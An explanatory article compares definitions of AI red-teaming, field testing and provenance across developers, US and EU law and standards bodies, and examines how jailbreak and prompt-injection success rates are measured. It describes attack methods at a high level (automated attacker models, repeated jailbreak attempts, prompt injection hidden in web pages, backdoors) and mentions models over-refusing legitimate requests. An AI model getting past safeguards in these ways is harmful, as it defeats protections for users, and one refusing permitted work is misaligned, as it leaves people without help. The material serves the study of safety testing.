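# How Red-Teaming, Field Testing and Content Provenance Are Defined Across AI Developers, Laws and Standards

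## How safety practices get their names and definitions

Red-teaming, field testing and content provenance are practices that AI developers, governments and standards bodies recommend, and in some places require, for AI systems. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. Field testing means observing a system as people use it in realistic or real conditions, without asking them to break it. Content provenance is information about where a piece of content, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, came from and how it has been changed. Organisations borrowed all three names from older fields, and they do not all define them the same way.

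Two documents from 2026 illustrate the problem. Google DeepMind published one in February with its model Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI published the other in September with GPT-6 Astra. Each document describes the model's abilities and safety, and both companies report red-teaming.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), other AI models do much of the attacking. For this "automated red-teaming", OpenAI instructed attacker models to get past the refusals of its earlier systems. Some could read the model's answers and adjust their approach over several turns. If the attackers had ten attempts, for example, OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it held out all ten times. OpenAI also used difficult requests from human red-teamers. In Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the attackers are people from "specialist teams who sit outside of the model development team",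 who pass high-level findings back to the developers. The card's paragraph on this work doesn't give the number of testers, attacks or hours. It reports that the model met the launch thresholds for child safety and that its general content safety was similar to its predecessor's.

Even within one company, "red teaming" can mean different things. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes the image generator's red team as a mix of internal specialists and recruited staff. Google (2025), in an update on its responsible-AI work, distinguishes security-focused red teaming, which simulates real attacks, from content-focused red teaming, which looks for other problems in what a model produces. A reader who learns that two models were both "red-teamed" therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether they were tested in the same way.

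"Red-teamed", used like this, is a label that puts an activity in a familiar category without describing it. A dictionary-style definition explains what the word means. For example, the online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". This distinguishes a red team from a burglar, who has no authorisation, and from an ordinary quality-control department, which does not emulate an adversary, but it is not enough to decide whether a particular team did the job on a given occasion.

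An operational definition states what people must do and record for a term to apply. "Fever" is a label, "abnormally high body temperature" is a dictionary definition, and "38°C or more on an oral thermometer" is an operational definition, because two nurses with the same thermometer will usually agree. A homeland-security glossary from the University at Albany (2019) gives a partly operational definition of red teaming. It defines the term as simulating an adversary's decisions or behaviour "where outputs are measured and utilized" to improve defences, so an exercise would not qualify if nobody measured it or used its results. The glossary does not specify which outputs to measure or how.

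An exact figure can still leave unclear what was measured. *Sandia Red Team hacks all computer defenses*, a press release from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, reports that its team beat 35 out of 35 information systems over two years. That count combines systems the team "successfully invaded" with systems for which it had "devised successful mock attacks", so it doesn't show how many the team actually got into, which a customer would presumably want to know.

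### Red-teaming: the enemy and the devil's advocate

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red-teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game which it says the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red was the Soviet Union. The red players in such games imitated specific adversaries. In Sigma II-64, a Pentagon war game about Vietnam, the red side at times had separate teams for China, North Vietnam, the Viet Cong and the Soviet Union, each with its own colour.

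Computer security adopted the term "red team" and kept its sense of acting as the enemy, so a security red team carries out a realistic attack that someone has authorised. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency (NSA) pioneered red teams for testing classified systems in the 1980s. Its best-known early exercise was Eligible Receiver in 1997, when an NSA team attacked the Defense Department's networks. Rich Marshall, who advised on the design, recalled in Security Magazine that the planners wrote the operation "as if we were attacking a real-world adversary", with legal restrictions built in.

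Red teaming has a second origin in the devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal rather than playing an enemy. In The CyberWire's *red teaming (noun)* (2021), a podcast episode on the term, Rick Howard suggests that the Catholic Church may have invented the idea in 1587, when Pope Sixtus V appointed a devil's advocate to oppose a candidate for beatification. By the early 2000s the US military was using "red team" for this role too. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, found "different views about what constitutes a red team" and adopted a broad one. Under that view, a red team may play the adversary, argue against the organisation's plans, or offer judgment from outside the normal chain of decisions. In each role, the team challenges the enterprise that set it up. The board's example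 of a devil's advocate was a 1998 committee on ballistic missiles under Donald Rumsfeld, which looked at the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions about the threat.

Both lines also assume that the organisation will let the red team win. The board cited the Japanese navy's war game before the battle of Midway in 1942 as a warning. The admiral in charge overruled the umpires when they ruled against the Japanese side. When the carrier force's staff were asked how it would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, they gave a vague answer and made no plan, and enemy carriers later appeared there in the battle.

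AI developers took the term "red-teaming" from both traditions, and people who work on AI testing still disagree about whether security or critical thinking matters more. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a position paper, argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming and would improve if its practitioners acknowledged this. Majumdar and colleagues think security people "coopted" what was originally an exercise in critical thinking, one that should begin by asking whether a project needs AI at all. The history they give only partly supports them, because a Prussian officer moving red pieces was playing an enemy as well as questioning a plan.

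Defining red-teaming as a security practice is awkward when harm can occur without an attacker. Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describe a public competition that did much to spread the term, held at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. Thousands of people signed up to coax eight language models into misbehaving, for instance by revealing a fake credit card number or insisting on a wrong answer to a maths problem. Getting a model to reveal a card number resembles an attack, but a child doing homework could run into the wrong answer. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on interviews with people who do this work, one of whom said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." Another reported that security professionals object that tests for fairness or accountability aren't really red-teaming.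 Their objection has merit if the term requires an adversary, but not if it requires only a deliberate challenge.

### Field testing and provenance

Field testing comes from engineering and medicine, which meant different things by it. Engineers test a machine in the field by running it where it will have to work, such as in mud or salt air, with operators who haven't read the manual. They stop when they have learned enough to fix the design. Medical researchers use "field trial" for a study outside the hospital or laboratory, such as the 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which involved more than a million American schoolchildren. Such a trial has a written protocol, a comparison group, a planned end, and consent from the participants or their parents. A company that says it "field-tested" a chatbot could mean either kind of test, but the medical kind supports much stronger conclusions.

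Software development made the term "field testing" even less precise. Singh and colleagues describe how web companies in the mid-2000s moved to a "perpetual beta", in which they released products early, kept changing them and relied increasingly on the public to report faults. By the early 2010s, firms such as Google and Facebook were paying outsiders for some of those reports through bug bounties. In both older senses, a field test is a distinct episode that somebody has set out to observe. In a perpetual beta the episode never ends, and users may not know that the company is still learning from the product's failures. Data on the product cannot settle whether ordinary public release counts as a field test, because that depends on how the term is defined.

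"Provenance" comes from the French *provenir*, to come from. In the art trade it means a work's chain of ownership, ideally unbroken from the artist's studio to the present. A gap raises suspicion of theft or forgery, especially if it falls in Europe between 1933 and 1945. Archivists use the word for the person or office that created a set of records. They keep each creator's records together and separate from everyone else's, because historians can learn more from a memo when it is still filed with the documents that originally surrounded it.

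Both uses assume a physical object and a custodian who keeps its records. A painting, for example, is in only one place at a time, and somebody holds its papers. A digital image can be copied exactly, and anyone can pass on a copy without its records. Engineers therefore have to attach the information to the file, hide a signal in the content, or keep a separate record to match the content against. These techniques do not all establish the same facts.

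Provenance concerns only origin, as it does in the older fields, though people who use the word sometimes forget this. A painting with a flawless provenance can be a bad painting, and a photograph with a complete record of its origin and edits can have a false caption. Data provenance is a separate term in AI for information about where a model's training data came from, and it doesn't show whether a given picture is genuine.

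### Documents that define terms

A definition binds people only as far as the document that contains it. Five organisations write many of the relevant documents:

- NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and guidance and does not act as a regulator.
- ISO/IEC is shorthand for the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish joint standards for information technology after votes by national standards bodies.
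- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three bodies, with CEN and CENELEC, that EU law recognises as European standards organisations.
- C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an industry group that publishes the specification for Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models.

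Their documents differ a good deal in what happens to someone who ignores them.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | What follows if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, including an EU regulation | A legislature | A regulator can impose penalties; courts settle disputed meanings |
| EU harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the European Commission's request | No penalty in itself, but the company must show in some other way that it meets the law |
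| Voluntary consensus standard | Committees of ISO/IEC or a similar body | Nothing, unless a contract, a tender or a law requires the standard |
| Government guidance | An agency such as NIST | Usually nothing directly, though buyers and courts may treat the guidance as a sign of good practice |
| Industry brief | A trade or industry body | Nothing, beyond the opinion of fellow members |
| Company policy | The company itself | Mostly embarrassment, though a false public statement can break consumer law |

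Harmonised standards are unusual because they are voluntary but can have legal effect. Once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This gives companies subject to an EU product law a strong reason to follow it.

Definitions are also copied from one document to another, and they can remain in use after the original loses its legal force. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined AI red-teaming for US federal purposes. An executive order directs government agencies and is not a statute, so a later president can cancel it, as President Trump did in January 2025. The definition still appears in an industry brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. The order referred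 to finding flaws "in an AI system", but the Forum quotes it as "in an AI model or system". The added words make it explicit that testing the model alone counts, without the filters, tools and interface that surround it in a product.

Definitions in official glossaries also change over time. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the US interagency body behind the red-team definition in NIST's glossary, asked readers for corrections in one edition of its own glossary, writing that a glossary must remain in "a continuous state of coordination" because terms change meaning. The committee later revised its 2010 edition to remove inconsistencies between the communities that used the definitions. NIST's older *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* (Kissel) carries notices that it is "intended to be informative" and that it is out of date. Anyone citing "the NIST definition" of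 a term should probably check which year it comes from.

Company policy is the weakest kind of document in the table, at least for an outsider. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to publishing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being open about its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the model had been through "pre-release testing" and that a card was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still hadn't published one. Its commitment had set no enforceable deadline, and "pre-release testing" is another label that doesn't specify what was tested.

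Differences in definition can cause problems in evaluation, adoption and comparison. Evaluation is the use of evidence to judge whether a system is safe and good enough for a given purpose. Adoption means an organisation takes up a practice and writes it into its procedures, contracts or rules. Comparison means drawing a conclusion from the difference between results for two systems or from two testers. Comparison is probably the most fragile, since the method must stay the same as well as the meaning of the term. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers should generally not compare its new scores directly with those in its earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. Google DeepMind gives a similar warning about its automated safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

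## What governments and developers mean by red-teaming

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It added that dedicated red teams "most often" do this work, using "adversarial methods". Its examples of what they might find range from harmful or discriminatory outputs to "limitations", so the definition also covers ordinary failures, such as a chatbot's inability to do long division.

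The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* contrasts this definition with the usual one in security, under which a red team emulates an attack. A test could count as red-teaming under the order without involving an attack or having any connection to security. The Center suggested that legal protections might have to change along with the definition. People who probe computer systems in good faith often depend on exceptions to anti-hacking rules, and an exception for security research may not cover someone looking for discriminatory answers.

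The order's reporting requirement was much narrower than its definition of red-teaming. It applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning very large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. These developers had to give the government the results of red-team tests and describe what they had done to improve those results. The order also directed NIST to write guidance for the tests. Until NIST did so, companies had to report any testing on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The list did not include discriminatory outputs, which are part of the definition.

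The order was also inconsistent about what a red team tests. Its definition of red-teaming referred to an AI system, a term that covered any software or hardware using AI, but the reporting duty applied to the model, which is one component of such a system. The interim rule covered only tests that a company "has conducted", so a developer that had run none apparently had no results to report.

The reporting duty lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He signed his own order in June 2026, after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the newer order relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, and its text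 rules out using the testing framework to create mandatory licensing.

The duty in the 2023 order has ended, but NIST's online glossary still defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* with the first sentence of the order's definition, which it credits to a NIST publication, SP 800-218A. The glossary's older entry for "red team" requires the team to emulate an adversary, so a team that doesn't do this could still carry out AI red-teaming without meeting the glossary's definition of a red team.

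NIST reworked the definition in its 2024 generative AI profile, a voluntary guide (AI 600-1). The profile places red-teaming under "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups, surveys and field testing, and adds "inaccurate" outputs to the flaws that testers might look for. In a later pilot, NIST (2025) ran red teaming, field testing and model testing as separate exercises. Under the profile, testers can be members of the public, specialists, a mixture of the two, or people working with generative AI. NIST advises organisations to obtain participants' informed consent and to pay them, as in research on human subjects. This advice fits recruited participants better than security firms hired to break into networks.

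The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had already defined red-teaming in its 2023 paper *What is Red Teaming?* as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The paper describes a cycle in which developers use testers' findings to decide what to measure and fix, then rerun the evaluations.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Generative AI profile | Industry brief |
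|---|---|---|---|
| Model or whole product | System, though the reporting duty covered models | Model or system | Systems and products, including data and infrastructure |
| Problems sought | Any flaw or vulnerability | Adverse behaviour, inaccuracy, weak safeguards | Harmful capabilities or outputs, threats to infrastructure |
| Human or automated attackers | Usually dedicated teams | People, or people with generative AI | Not specified |
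| Insiders or outsiders | Often in collaboration with the developer | Experts or the public, often in collaboration with the developer | Not specified |
| Before or after release | Not specified | Either | Not specified |
| After a finding | For the largest models, report to the government | Analyse further before using it in decisions | Apply safeguards, then evaluate again |

None of the three definitions sets a level of seriousness at which a finding should delay a release.

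The EU AI Act uses the term "adversarial testing" instead. Mindgard summarises Article 55 as requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to conduct and document such testing. Mindgard sells AI red-teaming, so it isn't a neutral source on how much testing the law demands. On its summary, the European duty goes further than the interim American one because companies must run the tests as well as document them. The wording could also matter, because a company might pass off a survey of confused users as a "structured testing effort" to find limitations but would have more trouble calling it adversarial.

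### Four companies under one definition

The Forum's brief defines red-teaming and then describes exercises at four member companies. A reader might not guess from these descriptions alone that the exercises are all examples of the same practice.

Microsoft learned of OpenAI's model GPT-4 in October 2022 and assembled more than 20 specialists from across the company, in fields such as law, security and engineering. They tested the raw model before Microsoft had added any protections of its own. They had no fixed list of dangers and looked for as many kinds of failure as they could. A few national security experts also had access. As the company developed Bing Chat, its first product to use the model, more than 50 specialists tested the application with protections in place, concentrating on certain features and risks each week. They found risks that the earlier round had missed, and Microsoft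 concluded that it had to test both the model and the products built on it.

To red-team GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals in fields from chemistry to education. It chose areas where it had seen problems before or where users were showing more interest. The recruits tested early versions of the model and versions with protections still under development. OpenAI used their findings to direct further research and testing, and published a summary.

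Google DeepMind used a language model as the attacker. This model wrote questions for a chatbot version of the company's model Gopher, and another automated model scored the replies. The process yielded about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. By this measure, the machine-written questions did as well as, or better than, ones that people had written for earlier research. However, the scoring model could recognise only the kinds of offence it had learned.

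Anthropic tested whether its model could help someone cause harm with biology. Its staff and outside experts first worked out which threats mattered most, what obstacles a malicious person would face, and which tasks would show that a model could help overcome them. Biosecurity experts then spent more than 150 hours with the model over six months in 2023. Anthropic taught them to "jailbreak" the model (get around its refusals) and gave them an interface without the public product's monitoring. The company then turned their findings into repeatable tests.

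Google DeepMind and Anthropic defined success differently in these exercises. Google DeepMind counted every offensive reply as a success. Anthropic judged the model's overall ability, reasoning that a single alarming answer was not enough to cause real harm because an attacker would need accurate help across many tasks. Anthropic had also shown its experts how to get past the model's refusals, so they were not measuring how well those refusals worked. Comparing attack success rates from the two exercises would therefore mean little.

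The 2026 cards from OpenAI and Google DeepMind show that the companies still differ on who should carry out the attacks. Microsoft relied mainly on its own employees for Bing Chat but has since turned to outsiders. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, a programme with universities, researchers and regional experts.

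### The "security theater" charge

For their survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) searched for reports and news stories about recent red-teaming and found six cases. Four are the exercises in the Forum's brief. The other two are an earlier Anthropic exercise with paid online workers and the public competition at DEF CON. The team acknowledged that this was a sample of what companies had chosen to make public. The cases show practice in the first years of generative AI.

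The team also classified 104 research papers. Across the cases and papers, they found differences in the purpose of the exercise, what was tested, the setting (including the testers, their resources and their methods), and the decisions that followed. Crowd workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, for example, while two companies described six or seven months of testing before release. With limited time, some testers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder attacks untried.

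The papers' assumptions about the attacker varied just as much. Many assumed an attacker who could only type prompts. Others gave the attacker enough computing power to search for strings of characters that defeat a model's safeguards, or the ability to tamper with training data. The survey also separated harms that people agree about, such as leaking private information, from harms whose definition or seriousness is disputed, such as hate speech. It classified 69 papers as dealing only with disputed harms and 19 as dealing only with agreed ones. It counted instructions for making a bomb as a disputed harm, partly because similar information is available on Wikipedia. A company that forbids such answers might well disagree with that classification.

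The differences among the papers probably somewhat overstate how much the meaning of "red-teaming" varies. The search terms included "jailbreak", and the team counted jailbreaking papers because the techniques seemed similar in spirit. A paper on getting around a chatbot's refusals may be about security even if its authors have no view on what a red team is. The six cases don't have this problem, and they still differ considerably.

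Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern about a model "verges on security theater", because the public definitions are too vague to support such a promise. Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer, and they did not apply the phrase to all red-teaming. They were also troubled that every exercise they reviewed found problematic behaviour, yet none led to a decision not to release the model. Companies often gave few details of how they fixed the problems. Only half the cases included public examples of the harmful behaviour, though one included a full set of 38,961 attacks, and none included the complete cost.

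A developer that finds and repairs a fault has good reason to release the model, so the fact that no company withheld one does not mean the tests were just for appearances. Stronger evidence that they were is that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked and had to take the developer's word for it. But in each of the survey's six cases, red-teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in 2026 shows that a worrying ability can now affect a release, whether or not the tests that revealed it count as red-teaming.

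The survey also covered public comments that NIST had invited on red-teaming. Even companies with red-teaming experience asked for concrete guidance, and at least one commenter used the term for both tests of a model and tests of a whole system. Feffer and colleagues responded with a list of questions for future exercises.

### How employers shape the work

Public reports contain little about what happens between a red team and its managers. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or were close to it. They recruited through professional and social networks, then through participants' contacts. The participants worked at tech companies, at universities, on government projects or for firms that test other companies' systems. More than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women. Interviews with such a group can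 show that something happens but not how common it is.

Participants defined red-teaming differently depending on where they worked. At the outside testing firms, it meant acting as a hostile hacker to look for security flaws. People at tech companies talked more about evaluating how a system and its users respond, and an expert in risk management compared the job to content moderation (removing harmful posts from websites). In several organisations, the people who attacked the system also recommended repairs, a job that security teams traditionally give to a separate "blue team" of defenders.

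Eleven participants described red-teaming that started only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. Serious flaws found that late can be hard to fix. While testing weather-prediction software, one participant's team got into the back end and paused the sensors connected to the AI system. The defenders, known as the blue team, had no way to repair the weakness. Managers at first thought the team's fabricated weather disasters might make good social media promotion, but they later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The participant said they wanted "the blue team to win".

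Ren and colleagues call this "organizational resistance". They use "mediocracy" for the habit of doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. One participant tested a government chatbot using a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant firm on AI safety. The engineer reasoned that regulators would go after the worst offender, and that the safest firm would give its customers a worse product.

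Familiarity caused another problem, which the researchers call "inertia". Testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for the faults that the training suggested, and so tried attacks that those colleagues had already defended against. This supports using outsiders, but outside experts had blind spots too. Psychologists who helped one company build a therapy chatbot supplied sound questionnaires, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI presented them.

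All of this evidence comes from participants describing their own employers, and the keyword lists are probably due in large part to Chinese content rules. The problem with late testing seems less specific to one country, since any company that has finished a product will be reluctant to rebuild it. But the problem is avoidable. Microsoft's specialists began testing the raw model while the company could still change what it built with that model.

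### Narrow, broad and sociotechnical views

On the narrow view, red-teaming means imitating a real adversary, which gives the test a clear goal and limits. A tester who plays a thief with a stolen password and a week to use it knows what to try, and everyone can see afterwards whether the tester got the data. The client can also check whether the team had the skills and access that a real thief would have. A general search for flaws has no such end point, so if it finds nothing, the team may have stopped too early.

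The narrow view also draws attention to attacks that typing prompts into a chatbot will miss. After the DEF CON competition, CSET warned that the public was coming to equate red-teaming with such prompting, which some experts consider closer to stress-testing software than to a security exercise. Hackers can steal a model and remove its safeguards, poison its training data, or plant a "backdoor" that makes it misbehave when the input contains a trigger word. Many AI systems don't accept written prompts. Confusingly, CSET calls prompting the "narrow" meaning of red-teaming, because it covers only one route of attack. CSET preferred a shared definition that includes both security and safety, so it only partly supports the narrow view described here.

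Security professionals have understandable reasons to favour this meaning. Clients already pay for their established craft, and those clients usually fear someone in particular. Governments worried about weapons have a similar reason to start from an enemy, as Anthropic did in its biosecurity work. But a team playing the enemy has little reason to notice the therapy chatbot's questionnaires, which troubled users even though no attacker was involved.

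The broad view counts any structured search for harm as red-teaming. The best argument for it is that developers of a new kind of system don't know beforehand what can go wrong. Microsoft's first group had no list of risks for GPT-4, and by exploring freely it produced one that later testers could use. If Microsoft had required a named adversary from the start, it would have had to guess which dangers mattered. On this view, members of the public can contribute without hacking skills, because they know things about their own languages, jobs and illnesses that a security specialist does not.

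A broad definition appeals to governments because a single term can cover both a biased hiring tool and a model that might help make a weapon. It appeals to companies because they can report very different kinds of work under a respected name. Feffer and colleagues accept red-teaming as a "big-tent idea" of this sort. But a broad definition causes problems when a law or contract requires red-teaming. CSET cautioned regulators that such a requirement, without a common definition, would be "wide open for interpretation", and a company could presumably meet it by having its own staff casually prompt the model for an afternoon. A broad definition is therefore more useful for deciding what to look for than for checking whether someone has looked.

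Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) take a sociotechnical view of red-teaming, treating people and institutions as part of the technology, and consider who decides what counts as a flaw and who does the testing. Their Microsoft Research essay, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, draws on their earlier studies rather than on new evidence or inside information. They describe red-teaming as probing a system "as an adversary would". A tester might also play a harmless user, however, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. Deciding whether the model's answer is a failure then requires a judgement about what that person needs, which a security manual can't provide.

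Gillespie and colleagues compare today's AI companies with early social media platforms. The platforms first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful posts, sometimes by little more than gut feeling, and often underestimated the harm to women and marginalised groups. AI companies readily admit that their models can produce harmful content but seldom explain how they decide what is harmful. Their employees may lack relevant knowledge of languages, history or law, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. Companies that bring in outside experts may offer them computing credits or prestige instead of money.

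The Chinese interviews supply some of the evidence that the essay lacks. When testers work from a list of banned words, whoever compiles the list decides what they can find. In the United States, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a presentation from March, lists a revision of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework among the government's plans. The revision would remove references to misinformation and to diversity and equity. The generative AI profile is a companion to that framework. If NIST makes the change, a red team that takes its list of harms from the framework might stop recording a false rumour about an election as a finding, even if the model had not changed.

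The labour half of the argument is about the strain on testers and their standing in the organisation. Testers must often think like a harasser or a terrorist and then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress that comes from acting against one's own ethical code, even for a good purpose. Ren and colleagues heard of a project in which six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. A woman who worked at another organisation said that managers there gradually moved women onto reviewing AI-generated pornography after men had complained or left. A team that is junior, exhausted or easy to replace will probably find less, and will have a harder time getting anyone to act on what it finds.

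Automation would spare people some of this. Of the 15 interviewees in the main part of the Chinese study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on existing ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Since then, OpenAI has made attacker models a regular part of its testing. Gillespie and colleagues worry that such tools may make the remaining workers less visible and take money away from their care.

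This view is useful to testers and to social scientists, who study institutions and working conditions and want access to both. It is less useful to purchasing officers and regulators, because it gives no rule for deciding whether an exercise was good enough. It is compatible with either of the other meanings, since someone must choose the target and decide what counts as harm whether the team imitates an attacker or searches for any harm.

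## Comparing red-team results from different testers

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that testers count as successful. Developers publish such rates to show that a new model resists misuse better than an old one, and customers can use them to choose between suppliers. Both uses assume that the rates are comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when that assumption holds, using jailbreaks as its main example. It concludes that the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and that each must estimate its own quantity accurately. A doctor would not compare a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, however large and well run the trials were. A 2024 workshop version, *Red Teaming*, took a stronger position, stating that such rates generally shouldn't be compared across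 time or settings.

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because testers usually divide by the number of goals rather than the number of attacks. A goal is a request that the model should refuse. A tester who tries ten times to get one forbidden answer and succeeds once will often record one success out of one goal.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

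Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of working on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then 1 − 0.98^k, which is 2% for one attempt, about 18% for ten and about 87% for a hundred. If instead 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is still 2% after a hundred attempts. A tester who tries each request only once can't tell these two cases apart.

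Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, fall between these extremes. The security firm Gray Swan tested it against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. VentureBeat reported that the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
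|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance each time | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 2% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, as published | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.5 if attempts had been independent | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |

The figure for ten attempts is close to what we would expect if attempts were independent, but the figure for a hundred is far lower than that assumption implies. Some targets were probably broken quickly, while others resisted almost every attempt. Gray Swan's attackers also adapted, which should have helped them on later attempts, so the differences between targets were presumably large.

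VentureBeat presents these as results from coding environments. The Decoder attributes the same three numbers to a Gray Swan benchmark and adds that rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. A reader can't compare that 92% with any of the Opus 4.5 figures without knowing how many attempts attackers were allowed.

Researchers sometimes compare success rates based on different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper reporting that a new jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time against one of Meta's Llama 2 models, compared with 31% for an established method. The 89% figure came from collecting 392 answers to each request and picking the most promising one, while the 31% figure came from judging a single answer to each request. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once about 98% of the time.

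The team then tested how often repeated tries alone would succeed. They took 160 requests from another study and put them to a Llama 2 model as written, with no jailbreak method. After 50 tries at each request, 83% of the requests had succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods in the original study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a clever method adds little to repeated tries. Llama 2 is an old model, but repeated tries would also raise the chance of at least one success on a new one.

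The right number of attempts to test depends on the threat model. Someone using a monitored account may get only a few tries before the company notices, while someone who has downloaded the model can keep trying indefinitely. A 2% success rate for one attempt and an 87% rate for a hundred could both accurately describe the same system, but for different attackers.

### What counts as a violation

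In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe a test that their company, Scale AI, ran in September. Scale sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments. People wrote 1,849 single-message prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Six models answered them, and another language model marked an answer as a violation if it was "offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on".

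An open-weight model, which anyone can download, had the highest violation rate, at 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 violations each.

All six models were given the same prompts and judged by the same definition, so the large gap between 44% and 16% is probably real. The 44% would be hard to compare with results from another test. A general explanation of how ransomware works isn't specific enough to act on, so Scale's judge presumably didn't count it. A tester who counted any answer about ransomware would have reported a higher rate from the same answers. The test also used single messages, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code.

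Scale has a separate system for grading how serious a finding is. Graders first score what the user asked for, without looking at the answer, because a harmless answer can make a request look innocent. They then ask what the user would still have to supply to do harm. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. A simple violation rate leaves out these differences, so a model that often gives minor help could score worse than one that occasionally provides a finished weapon.

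Attack success rate also doesn't measure the harm of refusing legitimate requests. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless to defenders, who ask most of the security questions, according to Oathout and colleagues. The researchers therefore count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too.

Some red-team requests don't clearly break the policies they are meant to test. The 160 requests that Chouldechova's team reused were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Even without a jailbreak, models were counted as failing on 31% to 52% of the requests. In the category for political activities, the original researchers had reported a success rate above 80% on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's ten requests against OpenAI's policy and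 found that answering would clearly break it in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly allowed in two.

A developer and an outside tester can also disagree about whether to count a single attack as a success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

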